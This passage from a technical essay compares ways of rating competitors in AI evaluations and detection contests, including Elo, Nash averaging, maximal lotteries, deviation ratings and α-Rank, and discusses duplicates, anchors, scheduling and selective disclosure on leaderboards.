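How much cycling to expect may depend on how good the competitors are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy playing share a common shape. If every possible strategy were placed at a height matching its overall strength, and the figure were wider where there are more cycles, it would look like a spinning top. Very few strategies lose to almost everything or come close to perfect play. In between are many styles of play, each good against some and bad against others.

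They support this partly with a proof that games such as Go contain very long cycles of strategies, with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go's case. The strategies in the proof use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The proof shows that such cycles exist, but it relies on strategies nobody would use in play.

The experiments are more relevant. Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of them they generated about 1,000 artificial players of varying strength, some of which tried to lose. They then looked for a mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means that many players of similar strength beat one another in cycles. In all nine games, the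 largest groups were made up of players of middling strength.

Some games built for theoretical study don't have this shape. In Blotto, where each player divides troops among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as play improved, because any fixed division of troops loses to some other one. A defender that must spread limited effort over many kinds of attack may be in a similar position.

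Li and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in more than 10,000 xiangqi games between people. They sorted players into bands by rating and found the largest groups at middling ratings. Three-way cycles were also most common among bands that won 40% to 60% of their games. The cycle count is weaker evidence than it looks, because random results would also produce a peak in the middle. Each player in a three-way cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so a player with w wins and l losses can belong to at most w × l cycles. That limit is highest when wins and losses are equal.

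Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated how cycles affect training. They started with a small population of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest player with a new one that beat the current population on average. Small populations kept cycling. In almost all the experiments on the nine games, populations above a certain size reached the strongest strategy, because each new player had to cope with many styles at once. In the Core War experiment described earlier, training against a longer history of opponents also reduced cycles among the programs.

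If the hypothesis holds for detection and red-teaming, organisers should look for cycles mainly in the middle of their tables and expect fewer as systems approach the best possible performance. But the best systems in this year's contest may still be mediocre compared with what is possible, so organisers should check for cycles at the top of the table too.

### When to keep Elo

Few real contests will pass the loop test exactly, but one rating per competitor is still adequate for most. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs that had met more than 80 times, the structure was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Their models with more parameters than Elo predicted held-out results better in many games, and the gains were largest in games known for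 cycles. In Connect Four, the extra parameters didn't improve the predictions.

Ratings also need much less data. They can predict a match between two systems that have never met, but measuring a cycle requires results for every pairing in it. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, an index that compares the cyclic part with the transitive part needed more than 1,000 games per pair to get close to its true value, though it gave a rough indication with far fewer.

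Weak cycles are often a reason to change which competitors meet rather than how they are rated. Xu and colleagues replaced the single baseline model with a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other, and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The underlying preferences were no more consistent than before, but no single opponent could distort the ranking.

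Organisers can reasonably publish ratings alone when the ratings predict hidden matches about as well as sampling noise allows and the table has no clear reversals. Otherwise, they should publish the exceptions next to the ratings. In the invented contest, with 100 texts per cell, all three contrasts between D1 and D2 are within noise, and D2 is better against every generator, so ratings describe those two well. D3's rating needs a note that D3 catches 70% of G1's texts, fewer than either of the older discriminators.

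## Nash averaging and other ratings that duplicates cannot distort

A team can reorder a leaderboard by entering a copy of a system that is already on it. In the invented contest, D3 catches 82% of texts on average and D2 catches 75%. If an exact copy of G1 joins the pool, D2's average rises to 80% and D3's falls to 78.75%, so D2 takes the lead although neither discriminator has changed. In the earlier fit, the same copy also reversed the Elo-type ratings.

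Copies also make a rating's predictions less accurate. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit to those three results gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo gives A only a 63% chance, because B's close matches now dominate the fit.

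Limits on submissions help, but they don't exclude near-copies. A team can use its whole allowance on small variants of one system, and ten teams that enter one system each may all have built on the same language model. Replay can add more near-copies, since a team's frozen entries from successive rounds may hardly differ. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that developers can easily crowd a leaderboard with closely related checkpoints.

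Near-copies can distort a ranking too. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents take three tests, and adding a slight variant of the third test moves the last agent to first place and the first to last. Organisers could remove duplicates by hand, but the ranking would then depend on how similar two entries must be to count as duplicates.

### The hardest mix of opponents

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the plain average with a weighted one and takes the weights from a game. For a contest with two roles it works like this:

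1. Treat the results matrix as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a discriminator and wants a high detection rate, while the other picks a generator and wants a low one.
2. Let each player choose a mix, meaning a probability for each system on that side.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes from which neither player can gain by changing alone.
4. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly.
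5. Score each discriminator by its average detection rate against the equilibrium mix of generators, and each generator by how often the equilibrium mix of discriminators catches it.

If S is the results matrix, p the mix of discriminators and q the mix of generators, the equilibrium solves

max over p, min over q, of pᵀSq.

The discriminators' scores are then Sq and the generators' scores are Sᵀp. Standard linear-programming software can find an equilibrium.

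The invented contest is small enough to solve by hand. D2 catches more than D1 from every generator, so the discriminator player never picks D1. Both remaining discriminators catch G3 less often than G2, so the generator player never picks G2. That leaves four cells:

| | G1 | G3 |
|---|---|---|
| **D2** | 95 | 50 |
| **D3** | 70 | 80 |

Let p be the probability of D2. The discriminator player's best mix catches G1 and G3 equally often, because otherwise the generator player would switch to whichever one got past it more. So

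95p + 70(1 − p) = 50p + 80(1 − p),

which gives p = 2/11, or 18%. The same reasoning for the generator player gives G1 a probability of 6/11, or 55%. The detection rate at equilibrium, known as the value of the game, is 74.5%.

| | Plain average | Weight at equilibrium | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 53 | 0% | 57.3 |
| **D2** | 75 | 18% | 74.5 |
| **D3** | 82 | 82% | 74.5 |
| **G1** | 82 | 55% | 74.5 |
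| **G2** | 75 | 0% | 92.3 |
| **G3** | 53 | 45% | 74.5 |

D2 and D3 now tie, and so do G1 and G3. Ties like these are normal, because all the systems with positive weight on one side must have the same score. If one of them did better, the player would put more weight on it.

Someone who used the weights as probabilities, sending each text to D2 with a probability of 18% and otherwise to D3, would catch at least 74.5% of the texts from any of the three generators. D3 alone guarantees only 70%, and D2 alone only 50%.

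The most surprising change is that G1 ties for best, even though it is the oldest generator and the discriminators catch it most often on average. It ties because D3 catches G1 less often than it catches any other generator. Without G1 in the table, D3 would win outright with 80%, ahead of D2 with 50%.

An abandoned generator therefore belongs in the pool if someone could still use it. If its method is public, an attacker could use it against a discriminator that no longer detects its outputs, so it should carry weight in the equilibrium. The organisers have a good reason to leave it out if it depended on a model that no longer exists.

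### What copies do to the equilibrium

Adding a copy of G1 to the invented contest creates many equilibria, because the generator player can split the 55% between the two copies in any way. The maximum-entropy rule gives each copy 27%. Every score stays the same, even if somebody enters a hundred copies.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove this invariance in general, along with two other properties. One is a limited form of continuity. If every cell of a two-role results matrix is accurate to within 5 points, neither player can gain more than 10 points by switching away from the mix computed from that matrix.

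The scores are also easy to interpret in simple cases. If each cell is exactly a discriminator's strength minus a generator's, all the weight goes to the strongest system on each side, and each system's score measures its performance against the strongest opponent. If all the discriminators have the same plain average and so do all the generators, every system gets equal weight. There is no formula for the cases in between. Nash averaging doesn't need the loop condition from the previous section to hold, so it still applies despite D3's odd result against G1.

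Organisers still have to choose the payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds for contests in which everyone plays everyone. Using log-odds in the invented contest changes the weights to 15% for D2 and 85% for D3, and to 40% for G1 and 60% for G3. The same systems tie, but the value can no longer be read directly as the share of texts caught. Detection rates are also safe to use here because the contest is zero-sum. It would not be zero-sum if generators were aiming for an AUC of 0.5.

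Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. They rescaled the scores within each game to between 0 and 1, then let one player choose agents and the other choose games. Human play tied for first with the best AI agents. The researchers concluded that the usual average had favoured AI because the collection contained too many games that AI agents played well. The tie is now out of date, since DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the human benchmark in 2020.

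### Jumps and unbeatable generators

The continuity result covers what a player can gain, but individual scores can still jump. In the invented contest, if D3's detection rate against G1 were 79% instead of 70%, D2 and D3 would still tie, at about 79% each. At 81%, D3 would catch more from G1 than from G3, so all the weight would move to G3. D3 would then score 80% and D2 50%.

D2 would thus lose 29 points from a two-point change in one cell. The value of the game would barely change, but the theorem guarantees only that. With 100 texts per cell, about one resample in twenty would produce this jump, so organisers should publish, alongside the scores, the share of resamples in which the tie holds.

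A generator that beats every discriminator causes a worse problem. Suppose G4 joins the contest and every discriminator catches 20% of its texts. G4 gets all the weight, and all three discriminators tie at 20%. If D1 happens to catch 21% of G4's texts, it ranks first, even though D2 catches more than D1 from each of the other generators. An entry that copied human-written articles would have this effect, because every discriminator would flag it at about the false-alarm rate and the ranking would depend on noise.

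Nash averaging gives the right answer here if an attacker can always use G4, because the choice between D2 and D3 then doesn't matter. But few organisers are asking about that case, since most contests involve several attackers with different means, and some of them won't have G4.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call Nash "a harsh master" and warn that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. The method also ignores any difference between tests that doesn't affect the results of agents in the pool. It treats two generators that fool today's discriminators equally often as copies, even if next year's discriminators will catch one of them easily. Organisers also learn nothing from the hardest mix in the pool about generators that nobody has entered.

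### The objection from voting theory

In a 2023 paper, Lanctot and colleagues tested Nash averaging on real benchmarks and found three faults: it needs comparable scores, discards most of the tests, and gives weights that depend heavily on which participants are included.

On raw Atari scores, the method would put all its weight on the skiing game, where scores run below −10,000. Rescaling the scores fixes that, but the equilibrium for eight agents then used only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie. When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and an agent that played at random, the method again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Rainbow, which beat each of the other agents on most games, tied for first both times.

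They found the same pattern on AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks. GPT-4 came first on seven of them. The equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on the eighth, web shopping, and GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Another approach treats the tests as voters. Each test ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so scores from different tests don't need a common scale. Its proponents prefer a rule called the maximal lottery. For each pair of agents, the rule counts how many tests rank each one above the other. The margins become the payoffs of a game in which both players pick agents. The lottery is the equilibrium mix of this game, and the agents in it are the winners. An agent that beats each of the others on most tests, known as a Condorcet winner, gets all the probability. Removing the winners and repeating the procedure gives a full ranking.

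In the invented contest, G1 ranks the discriminators D2, D1, D3, while G2 and G3 both rank them D3, D2, D1. D3 beats each rival by two votes to one and wins. Adding the unbeatable G4 doesn't change the result, because every discriminator catches it equally often, so its vote is a tie.

But adding one copy of G1 makes the vote two against two, so D2 ties with D3. Adding a second copy puts D2 ahead. A maximal lottery ignores copies of the competitors it ranks, but each copy of a test counts as another voter.

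Lanctot and colleagues regard sensitivity to copied tests as a strength because it lets organisers give an important test more votes. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue that protection on one side is not enough when anyone can submit tests. The first view is right for contests in which organisers choose every generator themselves, since they can reasonably treat the generators as voters. But in an adversarial evaluation the other side submits the generators, so the second view applies because a team could gain votes by submitting copies.

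Voting also discards the size of a win. D2 beats D3 by 25 points on G1, but the vote would be the same if D2 had won by one point.

### Rewarding tests that separate competitors

The trouble with G4 comes from rewarding the second player for difficulty, whereas Liu and colleagues reward it for telling competitors apart. They built their method for chatbot leaderboards, where users submit prompts and models compete to give better answers, and they treat this as a three-player game. The "king" and the "rebel" each pick a model, and the third player picks a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The prompt player gains when there is a clear difference between the two answers, whichever model wins. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff if it picks the king's model, to stop the two from settling on the same one.

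In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, but this is not guaranteed in other games, including those with a third player. Their equilibria can differ, as with driving on the left or on the right, and can produce different ratings, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

Ordinary maximum entropy is a bad rule here because it counts each copy as a separate strategy. With two strategies, A and B, the most even mix gives each 50%. If there are nine copies of B, it gives B 90% in total. Liu and colleagues therefore devised affinity entropy, which measures how differently two strategies perform and treats identical strategies as one.

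To test this, they compared the answers of 17 language models to 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times, for a total of 544,000 judgements. They then added copies of existing prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself had done badly. Its Elo rank had fallen considerably after 250 additions, but the equilibrium methods kept it first even after 500. When they chose the equilibrium by ordinary entropy instead, the rankings were no longer stable.

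That is good evidence for the invariance, which the mathematics already predicts, but poor evidence about which model was best, because the top-ranked model was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that judges may prefer their own answers. The guarantee covers only exact copies. With near-copies, the rankings got gradually worse but did not collapse.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues simulated how the choice of rating could affect which models developers build. They represented each model as a list of skill levels and each prompt as a mixture of skills, then repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the new models specialised in the skills that were most common in the prompts. Adding prompts chosen to separate the average pair of models made the specialisation worse. Under equilibrium ratings, the models improved across more skills.

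### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices and no player could gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. A strategy's deviation gain is its player's average gain from always using it instead of following the equilibrium.

The method looks for an equilibrium that minimizes the largest deviation gain. Strategies whose deviation gain equals that minimum receive it as their rating, and the method repeats the search for the remaining strategies. Several equilibria may fit the result, but they all give the same ratings.

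At an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, so no rating is above zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings equal the Nash averages minus the value of the game. In the invented contest, D2, D3, G1 and G3 therefore get 0, D1 gets −17.3 percentage points, and G2 gets −17.7 percentage points.

Unlike Nash averaging, deviation ratings work for any number of players and for payoffs that aren't zero-sum, and they handle blends of strategies. A generator that sent half of G1's texts and half of G3's would get the average of their ratings and leave the other ratings unchanged. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) gives some theoretical support for basing the ratings on coarse correlated equilibrium. Among methods that are continuous and consistent in the paper's sense, it is the only one that both treats strategies with identical payoffs as interchangeable and recommends a dominant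 strategy when one exists.

Marris and colleagues applied the ratings to 18 tasks from LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, using results from August 2024. They had two players choose models and a third choose a task that separated those models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first, each because of a different task. Claude was strong at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. Elo ratings nearly matched plain averages, and both methods gave the four models different ratings.

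A four-way tie is not much help to someone who has to choose one model. The breakdown by task is more useful, because a buyer who mostly needs summaries can see which model is in the tie because of its results on summaries.

The same design could rank discriminators, with generators as the tasks. G4 would then get no credit for being equally hard for every discriminator. But a generator's rating would measure how well it separates discriminators, and its team presumably wants to know how well it gets past them, so organisers would have to score the generators separately.

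### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) models a contest as evolution instead of looking for an equilibrium. The process starts with any pairing, such as D2 against G3. At each step, one side tries replacing its system with another. The replacement is likely to take over if it does better against the current opponent, and the parameter α controls how likely. *α^α-Rank* (2019), a later paper on scaling up the method, explains that a large α makes it almost impossible for a worse system to replace a better one. A system's score is the share of time the process spends with it in the long run.

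α-Rank copes with cycles because its process keeps moving around them. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes DeepMind's software library for games research, notes that α-Rank remains practical to compute in general games, unlike rankings that need a Nash equilibrium. α-Rank also supports separate populations, such as discriminators and generators.

With a very large α, the process in the invented contest spends 50% of its time with D3, 39% with D2 and 11% with D1. D1 gets a share even though D2 is better against every opponent. When D3 is facing G1, switching to D1 raises the detection rate from 70% to 80%, so the process sometimes makes that switch.

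Duplicates distort the shares that α-Rank assigns. Adding a second copy of G1 gives the generator side two ways to switch to it, so the process reaches G1 more often. D2's share rises to 47% and D3's falls to 40%. α-Rank can therefore replace Elo when the problem is cycles, but it does not solve the problem of duplicates.

The next table compares how the methods rank the discriminators in the invented contest.

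| Method | Original table | With a copy of G1 | With G4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | D3 first | D2 first | D3 first |
| Elo-type rating (least squares) | D3 first | D2 first | D3 first |
| Nash averaging | D2 and D3 tie | D2 and D3 tie | All three tie |
| Maximal lottery | D3 first | D2 and D3 tie | D3 first |
| α-Rank | D3 first | D2 first | All three tie |

Only Nash averaging ignores the copy of G1, and it is one of the two methods that G4 overwhelms.

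### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Some organisers want a full ranking with a number for each competitor, which lotteries and equilibria don't naturally supply. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons in the data. Minimising the exact count of contradictions becomes very slow with many competitors, so the method gives each competitor a rating and adjusts the ratings to reduce a smooth approximation of the count.

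The method guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating. Under Elo, such a player can rank lower, like the one in the previous section who narrowly beat both opponents but came second. On 865 sets of rankings from a public archive, the method's rankings disagreed with the best possible ones on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs. It also came closest to the best ranking on held-out games of Diplomacy, in a data set where most pairs of the 52,958 players had never met.

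Duplicates can still distort ratings from Soft Condorcet Optimization, because it approximates Kemeny-Young, a voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues list among those that copies of a competitor can affect. Copies of a test also count as extra votes.

### Recent uses

Most leaderboards still use Elo-type ratings. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* reports Bradley-Terry ratings for 39 models in each of Game Arena's ten games. Its chess table includes four successive Gemini Flash models, which could distort the ratings if they played alike. Their ratings span more than 230 points, so they are clearly not copies, but they may still share weaknesses that help some opponents more than others.

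There is evidence that Elo is often good enough. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied ranking methods that choose which agents and tasks to test next, including an online form of Nash averaging. Despite its known faults, Elo reliably reduced ranking errors in practice. Soft Condorcet Optimization performed about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on real Atari results. The experiments measured how quickly each method reached a correct ranking when nobody was entering copies to manipulate it.

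Researchers who evolve competing systems have more reason to worry about cycles. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares search algorithms written by language models with 15 established ones. It uses α-Rank and Soft Condorcet Optimization because the games have different scoring scales and because Elo assumes there are no cycles. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025) reports α-Rank shares, Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry for language-model agents that revise their own prompts after debates. The self-revising agents came out ahead on all three measures, which is useful evidence that the result doesn't depend on the rating method.

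Other work in 2026 tries to make the equilibrium less fragile. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the fragility with three chatbots and two groups of users. English speakers prefer the first chatbot to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery puts all its probability on the first chatbot if English speakers cast 51% of the votes, but only about half if they cast 49%.

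Their remedy, the robust lottery, is the mix of models with the best result in the group where it does worst. On votes from the chatbot leaderboard LMArena, divided into four groups by language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its weight over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and did considerably better in its worst group. It is also unaffected by adding inferior variants, which do no better than an existing model against any opponent. This property covers old checkpoints, which exact copy-invariance does not. Organisers of a detection contest could use topics or types of text as the groups.

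*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate equilibrium for each prompt, task or group of users, so different contexts can have different sets of winners. It adds a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from changing abruptly when the results change slightly.

The penalty that provides this stability can also let copies attract extra weight again. A common form of the penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, and splitting a weight between two copies makes that sum smaller. Balduzzi and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that a more stable approximation to Nash equilibrium loses the invariance to copies.

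A simpler approach keeps the plain average but adjusts the weights for similarity. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out rules by which similar items share their weight, so adding a near-copy mostly takes weight from the item it resembles. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends this to any measure of distance, without a cut-off for what counts as a copy. In the invented contest, two identical copies of G1 would share one generator's weight, and D3 would keep its lead of 82% to 75%. An unbeatable G4 would lower every discriminator's average without deciding the ranking.

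The organisers would have to choose the measure of distance and publish it before the contest so that teams could object. They could compare the texts themselves or how often each discriminator catches them. The second option is easier, but it can't distinguish two methods that each current discriminator catches equally often.

Organisers can test any rating for this weakness in a few minutes by duplicating each column of the results matrix in turn, recomputing the ratings and checking whether the leader changes. In the invented contest, copying G2 or G3 leaves D3 ahead on plain averages, but copying G1 does not, so organisers who rank D3 first should report that its lead depends on counting G1 only once.

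## Keeping a leaderboard comparable as competitors change

Suppose the organisers of the invented contest publish ratings after rounds 2 and 3, setting the pool's average to 1000 each time. The pool has four systems after round 2, and D3 and G3 join it in round 3. With the same least-squares fit as before, D2's rating falls from 1252 to 1154, although nobody has changed D2.

| | After round 2 | After round 3, average of all six set to 1000 | After round 3, average of the first four set to 1000 |
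|---|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 996 | 934 | 1001 |
| **D2** | 1252 | 1154 | 1221 |
| **G1** | 748 | 797 | 864 |
| **G2** | 1004 | 846 | 913 |
| **D3** | | 1203 | 1270 |
| **G3** | | 1066 | 1133 |

The shift in the zero point accounts for 67 of the 98 points. The newcomers are stronger than the older systems on average, so resetting the pool's average to 1000 lowers the older systems' ratings. The last column removes this effect by keeping the average of the first four systems at 1000.

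D2 still loses 31 points, because the new results don't fit the old ratings. Its lead over D1 is smaller against G3 than against the older generators. The ratings of the two old generators change even more. D3 does badly against G1 and well against G2, so G1 gains 116 points and G2 loses 90.

Withdrawals can also change ratings, especially when the tasks are changing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two kinds of task in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, so B would win about 55% of the time on an even mix. If D leaves before the second kind becomes common, B's record against it stays near 90%. In the simulation, removing D halfway through moved B and C up the ranking and A and D down.

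A new judge can widen or narrow all the rating gaps on a leaderboard. Liu and colleagues allow for this in am-ELO by multiplying each gap by a number for the judge's ability to tell competitors apart. If a new judge has twice the old one's ability, a 60% win rate becomes 69%, and a fit that ignores the difference would widen the gap between the same two systems from 70 points to 141. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a similar number for each language model judge in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They warn that more data can make a fit more confidently wrong if it treats unequal judges as equal.

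### How Game Arena holds its scale still

Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play one another at ten games, has to deal with most of these problems. The games include chess, poker, bargaining and a word game like Codenames. The pool grew from 23 models to 39 by November 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes how the organisers compute the overall ratings:

1. Reduce each episode (one complete game, or 100 hands of poker) to a win, a draw or a loss.
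2. Give every game the same total weight. If a game has N results, each one counts 1/N, so poker's 29,932 episodes count for as much as chess's 8,838.
3. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to all the results together.
4. Resample the episodes within each pairing and game 500 times and refit, to get a 95% interval for each rating.
5. Shift the whole scale so that the 15 models that haven't changed since the first release keep their original average of 165.49.

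The last step matters because the first release set its weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 0, and by November the weakest model was GPT-6 Luna. Setting GPT-6 Luna to 0 would have lowered every rating by 78 points, so GPT-5.5 would have appeared to lose 105 points instead of 27.

The intervals average about 14 points wide, still too wide to separate many neighbours. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows this kind of uncertainty with a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. By that rule, GPT-5.4, 15th in Game Arena, could be anywhere from 14th to 19th.

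### Scheduling the uncertain matches

Playing every pairing equally often would waste most of the budget on matches whose winner is already clear. Game Arena's scheduler therefore fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each game every few minutes and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

q = Φ(|d|/√V),

where d is the fitted difference in strength, V is the variance of that difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair keeps its full quota, usually 20 episodes in each playing order, until q passes 0.95. Above that, the scheduler keeps a fraction 1 − x³ of the quota, with x = 20(q − 0.95). The fraction is 78% at a confidence of 0.98, 49% at 0.99 and zero at 1. If later results lower the confidence, the quota rises again and the matches resume.

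The scheduler played 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%, which cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their quota, while those at least 500 points apart used 16%. The total includes two team games whose matches stopped too early because the scheduler mistakenly counted each episode as four results. The saving on the other eight games was 61.9%. These savings depend on the quotas, which the organisers chose for practical reasons rather than by statistical calculation.

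In an earlier chess tournament, 18 models had played every pairing 40 times. Replaying the scheduler on the recorded games used 1,462 of the 6,120 and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly got 97.9% right. The scheduler is good at ordering the models, as it was designed to be, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them any better than an even spread does. Its ratings had a typical error of 36 points, against 34 for the even spread.

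The schedule can also bias the ratings. In a simulation that removed each model and entered it again, the three top models finished 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The drop came from scheduling rather than sampling noise. The simulated scheduler stopped nearly all lopsided matches after two episodes, whereas the live one had played about seven, so close matches carried more weight in the simulation. This weighting affects the ratings whenever one number per model doesn't fit every result. Organisers who change their scheduling rules should therefore expect ratings to move. They can check for this effect by refitting the ratings with equal weight for each pair. In Game Arena, doing so reversed the order of 22 of the 741 pairs and moved no model more than four places.

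### What moved between two releases

The ranking of the 15 unchanged models stayed stable between the first release and November, even though 16 new models had joined. Only two of the 105 pairs among the unchanged models swapped order, and no model moved more than one place.

The ratings were less stable. GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6, and its two intervals, 302 to 319 and 276 to 290, don't overlap. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 21.5 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 19.2. In general, the strongest of the unchanged models fell and some of the weaker ones rose. Fixing the unchanged models' average makes their 15 changes sum to zero, but the gaps between their ratings can still change. Bootstrap intervals don't cover this kind of movement either, because they resample matches already played and don't account for new opponents or a new schedule.

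Ratings depend on which models form the baseline. Eight models from the first release kept their names but got a new harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising the most, from 46 to 147. The organisers treated each model with a new harness as a new entry and left it out of the baseline. If they had instead held the average rating of all 23 models constant, including these eight, the 15 unchanged models would have appeared to lose an average of about 23 points.

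### How anchors wear out

The 15 unchanged models are anchors, meaning frozen competitors whose matches link one release to the next. A contest with two roles needs anchors in each role.

An anchor is most informative when the result of a match against it is in doubt. If a system beats an anchor with probability p over n games, the standard error of the rating gap is about 174/√(np(1 − p)) points. For 200 games, that gives:

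| Win rate against the anchor | Rating gap | Losses in 200 games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 80% | 241 | 40 | 31 |
| 95% | 512 | 10 | 56 |
| 99% | 798 | 2 | 123 |
| 99.5% | 920 | 1 | 174 |

Over 200 games, the difference between winning 99% and 99.5% against a fixed anchor is a single loss, but it moves the rating by about 120 points. As competitors improve, they eventually win this often against every fixed anchor.

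Anchors can also fail earlier if teams become familiar with them, or if organisers or providers withdraw them. Game Arena stopped scheduling three of its 15 baseline models in early October, so those three never played against Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the top three models in November.

The model used as a judge can also be retired or changed. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that several benchmarks relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring, and that companies can update a closed model without announcing it. Their software records the judge and its settings for every run and supports judges with downloadable weights, which organisers can keep copies of.

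Lushtaku and colleagues also combine several collections of votes on chatbots, using the only model that appears in all of them as the common anchor. This puts the ratings on one scale, but any peculiarity of the anchor shifts the other models' ratings. For example, one collection has much more French than the others. If the anchor were unusually good at French, all the other models in that collection would look weaker than they are. With several anchors, organisers can compare the shift that each one implies and drop any that disagrees with the rest.

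### Chains of overlapping anchors

Organisers can add stronger anchors before the old ones become too easy to be useful. Each new set then overlaps with the one before, and these overlaps link the first edition to the latest.

Suppose each year's anchor beats the previous year's in 80% of 200 games. Each link then measures a gain of 241 points, with a standard error of 31. After five links the total gain is 1,204 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 31 × √5, or about 69 points. A direct match between the first and last anchors would be almost useless, since the weaker system would win, on average, only one game in a thousand.

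Systematic errors accumulate faster than random ones. If teams tune each new system to beat the last anchor, and this tuning inflates the measured gain by 20 points a year, the chain will overstate progress by 100 points after five years. Playing more games per link reduces the random error but not the systematic one.

Intransitivity can make even a short chain of comparisons unreliable. In the invented contest, D3 catches 95% of G2's texts, D1 catches 50% of G2's and D1 catches 80% of G1's. Combining the rating differences implied by these results gives D3 a lead of 752 points over G1, which predicts a detection rate of almost 99%. The actual rate is 70%, a lead of only 147 points. Organisers can only discover such an error by running some matches between distant systems, ideally in pairings where the weaker side still has a reasonable chance of winning. They should reserve part of the budget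 for these matches, because a scheduler that favours uncertain pairings will usually skip them.

### Private variants and selective disclosure

Public leaderboards also give companies a reason to shift their systems' ratings deliberately. Singh and colleagues examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

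Part of the advantage is luck. If all the versions are equally good and their ratings have the same standard error, the highest rating will exceed the true one by an average of about 1.5 standard errors for ten versions and 2 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, that is 15 points for ten versions and 20 for 27.

Singh and colleagues' own simulations suggest larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this fades as new votes arrive.

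A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 versions would be rated about 14 points too high. But if the versions really differ, the gain doesn't fade. Arena considers that a benefit, because testing does help companies find their best model. However, a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find what voters like than one that tests a single version, and the published rating doesn't show how many versions a company tested.

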